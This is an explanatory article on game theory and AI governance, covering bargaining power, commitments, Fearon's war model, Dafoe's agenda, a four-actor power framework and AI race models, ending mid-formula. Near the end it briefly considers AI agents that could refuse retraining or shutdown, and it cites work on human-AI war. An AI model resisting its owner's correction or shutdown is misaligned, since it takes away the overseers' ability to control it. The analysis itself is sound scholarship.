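# Game theory and AI governance: how policies change the bargaining power of states, firms and the public

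## What bargaining power is and how a policy changes it

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. AI governance consists of the laws, agencies, contracts, treaties and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Game theory helps explain AI governance because hardly anyone in that field can get a result alone. A government that wants safety tests needs firms to run them. A firm that wants to slow down has to guess whether its rivals will do the same. A town council that dislikes a proposed data center has to deal with a company that can choose another town.

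*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) describes a bargaining situation as one in which each side would gain from some agreement, but the sides want different ones. Bargaining power is a party's ability to get a larger share of what an agreement is worth. Policies change bargaining power whether or not anyone intends them to. An export ban, a subsidy or a procurement rule can change what a party gets if talks fail, which of its threats others believe, and how long it can wait. These changes affect later agreements, including agreements on matters the policy doesn't cover.

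### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game has players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player. A player can be a person or an organization that acts as one. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* why equilibria matter. If everybody believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would want to do something other than what was forecast, and the forecast would fail.

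An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Myerson's version, each player chooses to be friendly or aggressive. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Friendly | Aggressive |
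|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 30, 30 | 0, 50 |
| Aggressive | 50, 0 | 20, 20 |

Against a friendly opponent, a side gets 50 from aggression and 30 from friendliness. Against an aggressive opponent, it gets 20 from aggression and 0 from friendliness. Both sides therefore choose aggression and get 20 each, though they would get 30 each if both were friendly. Talking beforehand does not help much, since each side has the same reason to break an agreement as to refuse one. A penalty would help if someone can collect it. A fine of 25 on aggression reduces the 50 to 25 and the 20 to minus 5, so friendliness is better whatever the other side does.

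In a trust dilemma, which textbooks often call a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do so.

| Trust dilemma | Friendly | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| Aggressive | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

Mutual friendliness is now an equilibrium, and so is mutual aggression. With these numbers, a player should be friendly if it thinks the chance that the other will be friendly is greater than two in three. The players lack confidence in each other, so a policy that provides it, through inspections or a public announcement that everyone trusts, can work without a fine. The two games can look identical from outside, with both sides acting aggressively and blaming each other, but it matters which one is being played because the remedies differ. Scholars also disagree about how often the trust dilemma is a real obstacle. Myerson thinks whole societies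 can get stuck in the bad equilibrium, because one person who acts as if in the good one only lowers their own payoff from 20 to 0. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds it farfetched that two or three governments would stay stuck when they could simply talk.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs here come from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020).

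| Chicken | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | -1, 1 |
| Straight | 1, -1 | -10, -10 |

The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third, each driver goes straight at random one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred. The first driver to visibly throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then either swerve and lose 1 or crash and lose 10. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

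The analysis so far assumes that the players meet only once. Suppose instead that the same two players face the prisoner's dilemma today and the trust dilemma tomorrow. Myerson shows that both can then be friendly today, if each expects the other to be friendly tomorrow only if both are friendly today. A player who betrays the other gains 20 today but loses 30 tomorrow. The threat of punishment is believable because mutual aggression is an equilibrium of tomorrow's game, so neither player would have to act against its own interest to carry it out. This would not work with two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, because neither player has a reason to keep a promise in the last round, and both know that in advance.

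### Why fewer options can make a stronger bargainer

Throwing out a steering wheel is a move made before the game to change it. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) is the classic account of such moves and became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled coming up with the idea in graduate school and then seeing it in practice over five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

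The essay's example is the sale of a house. The buyer would pay up to $20,000, and the seller would accept much less. Both prefer any price in between to no sale, so each knows that the other would give up a demand for a particular price rather than lose the deal. Being rich or clever does not settle the price. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see this, so he has to accept $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer gets the lower price because the bet has made every higher price worse for him.

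This is a commitment, a step someone takes to remove or penalize their own later options so that others believe their stated intentions. A commitment holds only while nobody who could cancel it has a reason to do so. In the house example, as Schelling points out, the seller can offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet.

Hardly anyone places bets like this, but institutions can have the same effect. American diplomats who negotiate under a statute, when Congress will not meet in time to amend it, have a firm position that their counterparts can see. Union leaders who have persuaded their members that $2 an hour is within reach cannot accept $1.60, even if they would privately settle for it. Muthoo's general rule is that a party does better the more it would lose by backing down, and the less the other side would lose by doing so. A minority government in a strong democracy may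 therefore bargain well against a ruler who answers to nobody.

Committing to a demand is risky because the other side may do the same. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where a letter binds its sender once signed. If both sign incompatible demands before either letter arrives, there is no sale, although both wanted one. The same danger appears in models of bargaining between AI systems, such as DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. In practice, neither side knows exactly how strong the commitments are, and an outside observer can seldom tell a deliberate tactic from an accident of politics. That is a reason to be careful about reading strategy into what a government or company did.

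Threats and promises are announced responses to another party's choice. A threat would hurt that party and a promise would reward it, but carrying out either may also hurt the party that made it. A union might threaten a ruinous strike over a few cents to make an employer give in. If the employer refuses, the union gains nothing from the strike itself. Employers know this, so the threat works only if the union has committed itself to striking anyway, for instance by staking its reputation with other employers.

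A large threat that nobody believes has less effect than a small one that people do believe. Schelling suggests dividing a large threat into a series of smaller ones. If a donor government threatens to end all aid over any misuse of funds, it will probably not be believed, because ending the aid would hurt the donor too. It can credibly threaten to reduce the aid a little after each misuse. The terms must also be clear enough for everyone to see whether the donor kept its word. In 1950 the American agency running the Marshall Plan said it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. But it had not set base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, which made the announcement hard to believe.

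A promise, too, is useful only if the other party can rely on it. Corporations have a legal right to be sued, which helps them borrow money because lenders can hold them to repayment. A kidnapper may want to release a victim who would gladly promise silence, but the two may find no way to make that promise binding. Here too, small steps help. Two parties who will each give a million dollars to charity if the other does can alternate small payments, so that neither ever risks more than one installment.

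A threat also needs to come with a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. In Myerson's account of deterrence, a country that will attack whatever its neighbor does gives the neighbor no reason to behave. To deter its adversaries, a country needs a reputation among them for restraint as well as resolve.

Having fewer options can protect a party as well as strengthen its demands. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, so a robber has little to gain by threatening the driver. A mandatory secret ballot prevents a voter from proving how he voted, so he cannot sell his vote and nobody can usefully threaten him over it.

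Bargaining power also depends on which issues are negotiated together. Schelling gives an example with two projects that each cost 3 and are worth 2 to A and 4 to B. If the projects are negotiated separately, A will never pay for either, so B pays for both. But if B can link them and convince A that B will drop both unless A carries out one, A can either get nothing or pay 3 for two projects worth 4 to A in total. A then pays for one project, which halves B's costs. Linking two negotiations can also let a party make a threat that would have looked like plain extortion on its own.

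Sometimes many agreements would be acceptable and the parties only need to settle on the same one. A focal point is an outcome that stands out enough for each party to expect the others to choose it. When Schelling asked about forty people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place and could not communicate, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon as the time. Round numbers, old borders and precedents can also be focal points in a negotiation. A union would find it hard to stand firm on a wage of $2.07½, because $2.02¼ is just as good a place to stop, but it can stand firm on a cost-of-living formula that happens to produce $2.07½. Myerson treats much of law and political authority as a way of creating focal points. On this view, an arbitrator with no police force can still settle who owns something if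 both claimants fear a fight and each expects the other to follow the ruling.

### How the value of a deal gets divided

Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave economists in 1950 a way to put numbers on such bargains. Each side has a fallback, which is what it gets if the two reach no agreement (textbooks call it the disagreement payoff). Nash's solution is the agreement that makes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks as large as possible. When the parties are dividing something like money, this comes to a simple formula:

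share = own fallback + weight × (value of the deal − both fallbacks)

The two weights add up to 1. In Nash's original solution, each weight is one half. Later versions let the weights differ to account for factors such as patience.

For example, a firm and a state might negotiate a deal worth 100. Without a deal, the firm would get 40 and the state 20, so agreement adds 40. If they have equal bargaining weights, they split that gain evenly, and the firm gets 60 and the state 40. If a policy then cuts the firm's fallback, what it would get without a deal, to 10, agreement adds 70. Each side takes 35 of that, so the firm gets 45 and the state 55. The deal is still worth 100, but the state gets 15 more because the firm now has more to lose if they do not agree.

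Other policies run through the same formula in less obvious ways.

| Policy | Value of deal | Firm's fallback | State's fallback | Firm gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Cuts the firm's fallback | 100 | 10 | 20 | 45 | 55 |
| Raises the state's fallback | 100 | 40 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| Hurts both, the state more | 100 | 30 | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| Makes the deal worth more | 120 | 40 | 20 | 70 | 50 |

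Cutting the firm's fallback by 30 gives the same division as raising the state's by 30, but the two policies have very different results if the talks collapse. The two sides would be left with 30 between them after the cut and 90 after the rise. However, a deal after the rise would add only 10 to that 90, so a little spite or a small misjudgment could prevent it. The row in which both sides suffer shows how sanctions can backfire. With equal weights, the split depends only on the difference between the fallbacks, so a measure that lowers the firm's fallback by 10 and the state's own by 20 leaves the state with a worse deal than it had.

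Muthoo distinguishes between two kinds of fallback, what a party receives while the dispute goes on and what it would get by walking away for good. Income during the dispute changes the split directly. An alternative elsewhere matters only if it beats the deal already on offer, because otherwise the threat to leave is not credible. In his example, a seller values her house at £50,000 and a buyer values it at £70,000. If they are equally impatient, they settle at £60,000. A fixed offer of £59,000 from someone else would not change that price, but one of £65,000 would raise it to £65,000.

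Applying this to the firm and the state can reverse the result. Suppose neither earns anything during the dispute, and the firm could get 40 by leaving and the state 20. They would split the 100 evenly, because both do better with 50 than by leaving. A policy that cut the firm's alternative from 40 to 10 would change nothing. If the alternative had been worth 70, the firm would have received 70, and cutting the alternative to 10 would have lowered its share to 50. So to tell whether closing off a firm's other customers has weakened it, one needs to know whether those customers were ever a better prospect than the deal on the table. If talks might collapse through some event that neither side controls, what each would have afterwards does affect the split directly, and the side that is more afraid of risk gets less.

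The formula also treats the fallbacks as fixed, but the parties may be able to help or hurt each other while they disagree. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, showed that bargaining can then have many equilibria, some with long and wasteful delays, even if both sides are rational and know everything relevant. The worked figures are best read as showing which way a policy shifts bargaining power.

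Delay rarely hurts both sides equally. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) studies two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie, with a delay after every refusal. A player compares each offer with what it could get in the next round, minus the loss from delay. A patient player loses little by refusing, so the other has to offer it more to reach a deal now. If each round of delay reduces the value of the patient side's share by a tenth and the impatient side's by a fifth, the patient side gets about 71 percent of the pie when it proposes first and about 64 percent when the other side does. If each side instead loses a fixed amount per round, and the first proposer loses less, the first proposer gets the whole pie. In these results the players agree at once, so the ability to wait affects the division even though no one waits.

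Bargainers can prepare for delay. Muthoo mentions unions that build up strike funds, firms that stockpile finished goods, and Margaret Thatcher's British government, which had the Coal Board store a year's worth of coal before it confronted the miners. But real bargainers do not follow the model exactly. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal costs of delay and found that learning and fairness mattered as well as rationality. The explanation that best fitted the data included a bias toward refusing inequitable offers. A party that presses a strong position to the limit may therefore get less than the theory predicts, or nothing.

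### Why good deals fail when power is shifting

If fighting is costly, some settlement should exist that both sides prefer to a fight. Fearon asked why wars happen anyway, and found two main answers that do not rely on anyone being irrational. (He allows a third, that some stakes cannot be divided, but finds it less convincing.)

Private information is one reason bargaining can fail. Before they went to war in 1904, Japan knew far more than Russia did about how good the Japanese army was. Telling the Russians would not have worked, because a weak Japan would have made the same claim, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Strikes can have a similar cause. Firms with good revenue and firms with poor revenue both say they can't afford higher wages, and workers can tell them apart by their willingness to sit through a strike.

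The other answer is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side will later have reason to break it. This can happen even when both sides know everything, including each other's strength. For example, suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 per period for four periods. If they fight, the winner takes the prize for all remaining periods, and each side suffers a one-time loss of 0.1. A's chance of winning is 0.5 in the first period and 0.8 in each later period.

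If B fights at once, it has an even chance of winning a prize worth 4 over the four periods, less a cost of 0.1, so it expects 1.9. If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole first-period prize, worth 1. From the second period on, B's chance of winning a war is only 0.2, so fighting over the remaining three periods would bring it 0.6 less 0.1, or 0.5, and A has no reason to concede more than that. B therefore gets at most 1.5 by waiting, so it attacks.

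War leaves each side with 1.9, less than the 2 each would have got by splitting the prize evenly in every period. A would agree to that split today, but from the second period it could insist on keeping 2.5 of the remaining 3 instead of 1.5, and B would have to accept. B fears these later peace terms, not a later attack. Fearon adds that B has a commitment problem too, since it cannot commit to fighting later rather than accepting A's higher demands. With these numbers, being able to make that commitment would help B, but not enough to make waiting better than fighting now. A would expect 2.3 from a war in the second period, so it would concede at most 0.7 of the remaining 3 to avoid one. B would then get at most 1.7 in total by waiting, compared with 1.9 from war now.

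The size of the shift matters most. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.6 instead of 0.8, B could get up to 2.1 by waiting, and there would be no war. In this example, war breaks out only if A's chance rises above two in three. A higher cost of war would do less to prevent it than one might expect, because B would face that cost later as well as now. The cost would have to exceed 1, a quarter of the prize, before B preferred to wait.

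One way out, according to Fearon, is for the rising side to limit its own growth or hand over some of the sources of its new strength, which it may do willingly if the alternative is an attack. An outside enforcer could also hold A to the even split, but countries seldom have one. The problem is worse when the thing being negotiated is itself a source of power, because a small concession today weakens a party in every later round. Partly for that reason, Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, and the Soviet Union invaded.

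The historical evidence for this argument is suggestive. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk a war. He does not think it caused the war by itself. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* has since applied the argument to AI systems whose abilities grow quickly.

### Five questions to ask of any policy

1. Who are the players? Fearon's model treats a country as a single mind. Most countries have a legislature and courts that can tie a negotiator's hands, sometimes to the negotiator's advantage. The public (people acting as voters, workers, consumers, residents and litigants) rarely acts as one player, and a policy may strengthen some of these groups against others.
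2. What does each get without a deal? This means both what comes in while the dispute lasts and what a party could get by leaving for good. A change in the second may have no effect.
3. Who can commit? A threat or promise is only as good as the reason to carry it out when the time comes. It is worth finding out who could release a party from its word, and what they would want in return.
4. Who moves first, and what can each observe? Moving first wins a game of chicken only if the other driver sees it. Where nobody can see whether a party is complying, an agreement has to rest on something visible that stands in for it.
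5. How do these change over time? A party that expects to grow weaker has a reason to act early, and one that expects to grow stronger will have trouble making promises that anyone believes. A measure that worsens a rival's fallback this year also gives the rival a reason to spend the next few years building a better one.

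## Two frameworks for reading AI policy as a strategic move

Schelling drew his examples from diplomacy, labor disputes and house sales. Two later works apply similar reasoning to AI policy as a whole. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, listed the questions he thought researchers should answer about AI and power. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, mapped how governments, firms, the public and some AI systems hold power over one another. *The Digital Gorilla* cites both Schelling and Dafoe for the idea that a policy is a strategic move.

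### What Dafoe asked in 2018

Allan Dafoe wrote his agenda at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at the University of Oxford. Among other things, he wanted to know whether AI favors whoever moves first. If it does, waiting puts firms and armies at a disadvantage, so they will want to deploy new capabilities quickly. In the extreme case, one actor's lead might be large enough to let it dominate the world. Dafoe defines a technology race by the large gains from being ahead of others, which give competitors a reason to sacrifice safety and transparency. He thought it plausible that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small. If so, a policy that helps a laggard catch up adds to the danger. But he did not treat the point as settled, and he cited an economic model in which competitors race hardest when they are far apart.

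Dafoe also asked how AI would shift power between states and within them. If AI makes attack easier relative to defense, every state is less secure, and if it favors defense, a world with several great powers is more stable. Inside a country, autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people without the consent of military officers, whose refusal has historically been one check on rulers. AI might also help citizens act together, for example by letting a voter promise to support a third-party candidate if 40 percent of the electorate agreed to do the same. People can rarely make conditional promises like this in large numbers today because they have no easy way to collect and match them.

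Dafoe's economic questions start from the fact that AI services are expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each additional customer. A firm with more customers also gets more data, which improves its product and attracts more customers. Dafoe worried that a few firms would end up with most of the value, and that countries without such firms would spend heavily on national champions. If AI companies can easily move abroad, they have more bargaining power over taxes, and governments may compete to tax them less. He asked whether these companies' assets are tied closely enough to one place to prevent this.

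The last of these questions is about commitment. Great powers have no court above them to enforce their agreements. Dafoe asked whether they could write costly penalties into contracts that an AI system would adjudicate. He also suggested six conditions that make international cooperation on AI more likely:

- both sides see a strong interest in a deal
- they trust each other
- they agree on what compliance means
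- they can verify it quickly and publicly
- neither would suffer much if the other cheated
- neither has much to gain by cheating

He thought AI compared badly with other fields on the last four. It might do better on the first if governments came to believe that an unrestricted race could threaten human survival. He also considered relations between China and the West fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races. He made this judgment before the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips.

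### Which questions became formal models

Mathematical work on AI races predates Dafoe's agenda, which cites a 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which competing teams skimp on safety to win. Researchers have since written many more models of rival developers. In *To regulate or not* (2019), unsafe developers move faster, while *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) covers agreements to slow down. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested the effect of the leader's margin on human players and reports that they took more risks when they were behind. It is still an open question whether the winner of a real race could turn a lead into lasting dominance, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a key issue.

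Dafoe noted that it may be easier to agree on sharing future wealth now, while nobody knows who will have it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds that idea to the Armstrong model. A firm that has promised to share its winnings gains less by coming first, and its rivals lose less by coming second, so both have less reason to neglect safety. But the promise has to bind the winner, who will have the most reason to break it.

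Researchers already had a partial answer to the question about commitment. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program, an idea that dates from the 1980s. Suppose two players face the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs used earlier, and both submit a program that is friendly if the other program is identical to it and aggressive otherwise. Both get 30, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 20 because the opponent's program is then aggressive. Mutual friendliness is therefore an equilibrium, even without repeated play or fines.

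This works only if each side knows what the other is running. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that such commitments are less reliable when a player cannot inspect all of the code or when someone can change it after the inspection. Two rival governments would worry about both problems. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes an experiment closer to Dafoe's proposal, in which AI agents in a board game negotiated over which tiles they would cover for each other. The researchers turned some of these agreements into self-enforcing code and left others in ordinary language for a judge to apply. The stakes were points in a game, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a great power would accept an unfavorable ruling.

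Better commitments do not help everyone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems that can bind themselves to a course of action could also make extortion and brinkmanship more effective, as when both drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents that cooperate well may do so at the expense of people outside the agreement.

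### Four actors and five kinds of power

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a Four Societal Actors framework that is broader but less precise than these models. The actors are the People (individuals and communities), the State (the institutions of government), Enterprises (corporations and other centers of private economic power) and AI. They count an AI system as an actor only if other actors have to treat it as making decisions. They assign universities and other organizations to one of the main actors based on who funds them and whom they answer to.

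Each actor can hold five kinds of power. Economic power is the ability to give or withhold resources. Epistemic power is control over data and what counts as fact, while narrative power is influence over how people interpret the facts. Authoritative power depends on others accepting an actor's right to command. Physical power includes force and control of infrastructure. Actors can use one kind of power to gain another. For example, a company that knows more about a market than its customers do can use that knowledge to make money.

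The framework also lists ways each actor can check the others. This table shows some of these checks, with the actor doing the checking on the left.

| Who checks | People | State | Enterprises | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | Voting, protest | Strikes, lawsuits, consumer choice | Refusing to adopt it |
| State | Policing, surveillance | – | Antitrust, taxes, procurement | Bans, export controls, kill switches |
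| Enterprises | Pricing, product design | Lobbying, ownership of cloud services | – | Ownership, control of training data |
| AI | Manipulating choices, eroding attention | Outpacing regulation, spreading misinformation | Displacing labor, disrupting markets | – |

On this account, a policy is a move that strengthens or weakens one of these checks. To analyze a dispute, an analyst identifies the two actors, the kind of power they are contesting and which of them normally has the advantage, then looks for the event that changed this. For example, a government may introduce AI surveillance in an emergency and keep it afterwards. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest sunset clauses, which end such programs automatically on a set date. In bargaining terms, a sunset clause is a commitment, though a weak one if the legislature can easily renew the program.

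### An example: software that manages workers

One of the paper's three worked examples concerns economic power between Enterprises and the People. Platforms use AI to set gig workers' pay, screen applicants and monitor performance. The paper argues that these systems change working conditions faster than workers can organize, and that they break up workers' collective bargaining position. It cites earlier research that such systems tighten managers' control and make decisions harder to contest, but does not estimate how much pay workers lose.

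The bargaining formula shows why splitting workers up would matter. Suppose a shift brings in 100, to be divided between a platform and a worker who could earn 30 elsewhere. If one worker refuses the shift, the platform gives it to someone else and keeps 60. Agreement adds only 10, so with equal bargaining weights the worker gets 35. If all the workers refuse together, the platform can replace few of them and expects to keep only 20 per shift. Agreement then adds 50, and each worker gets 55 for the same work because the platform's fallback is much worse.

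Software may also strengthen the platform by leaving supervisors unable to make concessions. If a supervisor cannot override an automated schedule, there is little point in pressing him to change it. The sign on the truck in Schelling's example discourages a robber in the same way.

The proposed remedies affect different parts of this bargain. Extending collective bargaining rights to algorithmic management would let workers refuse together again. Access to performance data and to the rules for setting pay would help them tell whether a low offer reflects weak demand or hard bargaining by the employer, without having to strike to find out. Portable benefits, which a worker keeps when changing employers, would improve the worker's fallback. If they raised it from 30 to 36, a worker bargaining alone would get 38 instead of 35. That assumes the benefits support the worker while the dispute lasts.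 If they only make it easier to leave for a job that is still worse, pay may not change.

### What the framework cannot settle

The numbers in that example are not from *The Digital Gorilla*. The framework has no payoffs, strategies or equilibrium, so it can suggest which side a policy favors but not how the other side will respond or whether that response will cancel the benefit. The paper predicts that firms will find ways around rules, and it leaves game models and simulations to future research.

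*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal model of users, developers, regulators and commentators, such as journalists, who advise users on whether to adopt an AI product. In one set of numbers, a developer earns 4 if the user adopts the product and pays 0.5 to make it safe. If a commentator has investigated the developer and the user follows the advice, a safe developer gets 3.5 and an unsafe one gets nothing. If the commentator guesses and is right half the time, a safe developer gets 1.5 on average and an unsafe one gets 2. An effective regulator who fines unsafe developers 1.5 lowers the unsafe developer's average to 1.25, so safety is again more profitable.

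Good reporting can therefore replace regulation in this model, but only while commentators have a reason to investigate. When they gained little from accuracy and lost little from mistakes, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased. Balabanova and colleagues chose the values for these gains and losses rather than measuring them, so their model is no better grounded in data than the Four Societal Actors framework. But anyone can change a value and check whether the conclusion still holds. The two works also differ on who counts as a player. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues treat the media as an environment in which others act, which makes it harder to ask what would lead journalists to investigate.

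A second weakness is that the framework treats each actor as one player. Customers who want cheap deliveries and couriers who want higher pay both belong to the People. The State includes presidents, legislatures and courts, which often oppose one another. The diagonal in the table of checks is blank, so the table omits rivalry between two AI companies or two governments, which was Dafoe's main concern. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge that there are many states, firms and AI systems, and they limit their argument to liberal democracies with market economies.

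They want governments to monitor the balance of power and step in when certain triggers occur, such as a rise in market concentration or in "volatility scores". But they give no threshold for any trigger. The Marshall Plan's offer of larger allotments had the same flaw. A firm has little reason to fear a threshold that officials can set after the fact, and officials under pressure can say it has not yet been reached.

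The framework is more useful for noticing what a formal model leaves out. Most bargaining models take the parties' beliefs and preferences as given, but epistemic and narrative power can change what people want before any negotiation begins. Legitimacy is also hard to express as a payoff. When the British government canceled school exams in 2020, it used an algorithm to assign grades, and the algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools. The government had legal authority and the students had no formal say, but public outcry forced it to drop the results. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues explain that an AI system gets its authority from the institution that uses it. The system cannot apologize or promise to reform, so one visible failure can destroy trust in it and damage the institution too.

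### Should AI systems count as players?

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' test is whether others must adapt to a system, treat its outputs as decisions and find it hard to bypass. They do not claim that AI systems are conscious or deserve legal rights. Corporations and states pass this test without having minds of their own, and courts and diplomats treat them as single actors because it is practical. Some AI systems seem to pass it too. A bank freezes an account because a fraud detection system has flagged it, and an organization that has rebuilt its procedures around such a system may find removing it very disruptive.

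The argument for treating AI systems as players in their own right is stronger for agents that trade or negotiate. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that such agents may be able to base their choices on each other's source code, and that their preferences may change during a game. An analyst who treats an agent only as an extension of its owner could miss both possibilities.

But the test is too easy to pass. A traffic light would pass it, because drivers must adapt to it, respond to its signals and accept that they cannot override it, but drivers do not bargain with it. A player also needs preferences, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues do not say what the AI actor's preferences are, so there is no way to work out what would threaten or reward it. In their own examples, people made the final decisions. Amazon scrapped a hiring tool that had marked down women's résumés, and British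 ministers withdrew the exam grades. The platform example works just as well without AI as a player, because the platform chose the software and keeps the money. Calling the software an actor might even help the platform avoid blame, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues concede that their approach does not settle who is accountable for harm.

An owner who can retrain an AI system or switch it off has no need to bargain with it, so most policy disputes are clearer if the system is treated as something its owner uses, sometimes to commit itself to a course of action. That would change if a system could prevent its owner from doing either. *An Economy of AI Agents* raises the question of whether AI agents will allow humans to alter their preferences. An agent that could refuse would have its own fallback if bargaining failed, and Goldstein's argument about war between humans and AI concerns such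 agents.

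## When rival AI developers slow down by choice: models and experiments

Most of the formal models that followed Dafoe's agenda treat AI systems as products and their developers as the players. Researchers built them to find out whether competing developers would ever slow down without a law requiring it. In the most detailed of these models, firms that care only about profit can slow down, but only if a disaster threatens their own profits enough. It also helps if each firm can soon see whether the other has slowed down.

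### An early model: giving up safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If that level is 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that hurts every team equally.

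A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 minus a number that Armstrong and his coauthors call enmity. With an enmity of 0, teams don't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The table uses their formulas to show the chance of disaster in three races, depending on what the teams know.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
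|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, capability up to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, capability up to 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, capability up to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity generally make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, in every row the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. Such a team can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race or only add danger to a win it would have had anyway. Once everyone's capability is public, close rivals know that a small cut could decide the race. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could choose 0.1 and win. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, the highest level at which the rival can't overtake it even by giving up all precautions, and wins with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

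When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks and strong ones can be careful. This is usually safer than full information, but the last row shows that full information is safer when teams don't much mind losing and capability matters little. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested sharing information in some races and keeping it secret in others, though they noted that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

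This result depends on the team with the best score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the race in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. How much a lead matters in their model depends on a number called decisiveness. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time when decisiveness is 6, and more than 99 percent of the time when it is 50. In their main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, a close rival has less to gain by cutting safety, while teams that learn they are far apart still compete less.

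Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented the rush. But this was a race to build more missiles, and the model is about how carefully to develop a new technology, so the case supports the model only loosely. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose their cases to illustrate the model, which makes them a poor test of it.

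In both models, each side chooses its safety level only once, so it can't slow down in response to a rival slowing down. The models therefore can't show whether restraint by one developer would lead to restraint by another.

### Two firms that can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh released in September 2026, models two rival firms that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

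There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disasters arrive, so a yearly hazard of 0.1 means about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster within a year. Two firms that have reached the threshold can avoid all risk by pacing, which means advancing at the same speed as the threshold, g. Because the hazard depends only on the leader's position, a firm that slows down while an equally capable rival races ahead does not reduce the risk.

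A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's. Development itself costs nothing, so if both firms race, each one's profit grows by α − β a year.

The simplest version has the same hazard at any distance above the threshold. If the firms start level and exactly on the threshold, the two possible futures are worth this much to each firm, measured in years of its current profit:

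value of pacing together = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

value of racing together = 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + hazard)

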